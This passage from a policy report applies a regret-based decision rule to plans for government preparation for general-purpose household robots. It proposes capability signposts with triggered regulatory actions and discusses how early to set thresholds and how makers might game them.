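Under the regret rule, adding a plan that the government rejects can also change its choice among the other plans. Suppose an official proposes a fourth plan, a crash programme to build a national robot industry. It would cost 60 if robots stay limited, but only 5 if they become general, because profits would repay most of the spending. The lowest possible cost in the general future falls from 40 to 5, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation to 45 and of full preparation to 35. The crash programme has a largest regret of 60, so the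 government would reject it but switch from staged to full preparation. Planners who use the regret rule should check whether adding or removing plans changes the result.

Staged preparation also depends on noticing in time that robots are becoming general. Suppose that in a future with general robots, staged preparation costs 50 if the government notices the warning in time and 90 if it doesn't. If the government misses half of such warnings, the average cost is 70, as in the third row of the table, and staged preparation is the cheapest plan over a much narrower range.

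### Signposts for robots

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies monitor AI abilities, set triggers that automatically bring in stricter controls, and review everything every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework. It covers AI systems in general, but a government could do the same for robots with signposts like these. The numbers are illustrative.

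| Signpost | Action |
|---|---|
| An independent laboratory finds that a robot completes 90% of ten common chores in 100 unfamiliar homes | Bring the draft certification rules for household robots into force |
| Independent tests confirm that a robot can learn to use a new tool from one demonstration | Require makers to block knives and power tools until they have assessed them |
| A touch-sensitive robot hand survives a year of factory work | Repeat every safety test that relied on robots being clumsy, such as those with locks and medicine bottles |
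| Remote operators take over less than once in 100 hours of use | Check how the robots behave when no operator is available |
| The number of registered household robots reaches 100,000 | Start building a full inspection agency and rehearse an emergency stop of one whole model |
| Chore scores in unfamiliar homes do not improve for two years | Stop expanding the programme and move some inspectors to other work |

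The last signpost matters because staged preparation is cheap only if the government can also scale it down. An agency with no agreed reason to shrink will probably keep growing, even if robots' capabilities stay limited.

A government has to set each threshold early enough to leave time to act. Suppose the existing inspectors can handle 800,000 household robots, a larger agency takes 18 months to build, and the number of robots doubles every six months. The number will double three times while the government builds the agency, so work has to start at 100,000 robots. If the agency took three years to build, work would have to start at 12,500. The legal research institute LawAI similarly argues in *Radical Optionality* that building the institutions to govern advanced AI will take years, so society cannot wait until the abilities exist to start.

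Companies may try to avoid triggering a signpost once they know its consequences. A maker could record fewer operator takeovers by telling staff to wait longer before stepping in. Inspectors should therefore check the maker's logs against injury reports and visits to a random sample of homes.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action altogether. A government can reduce this risk by basing thresholds on things people can count and by naming in advance the official who decides. Lawyers could argue for years about whether robots have become "general-purpose", but would find it much harder to dispute that a public register contains 100,000 of them.
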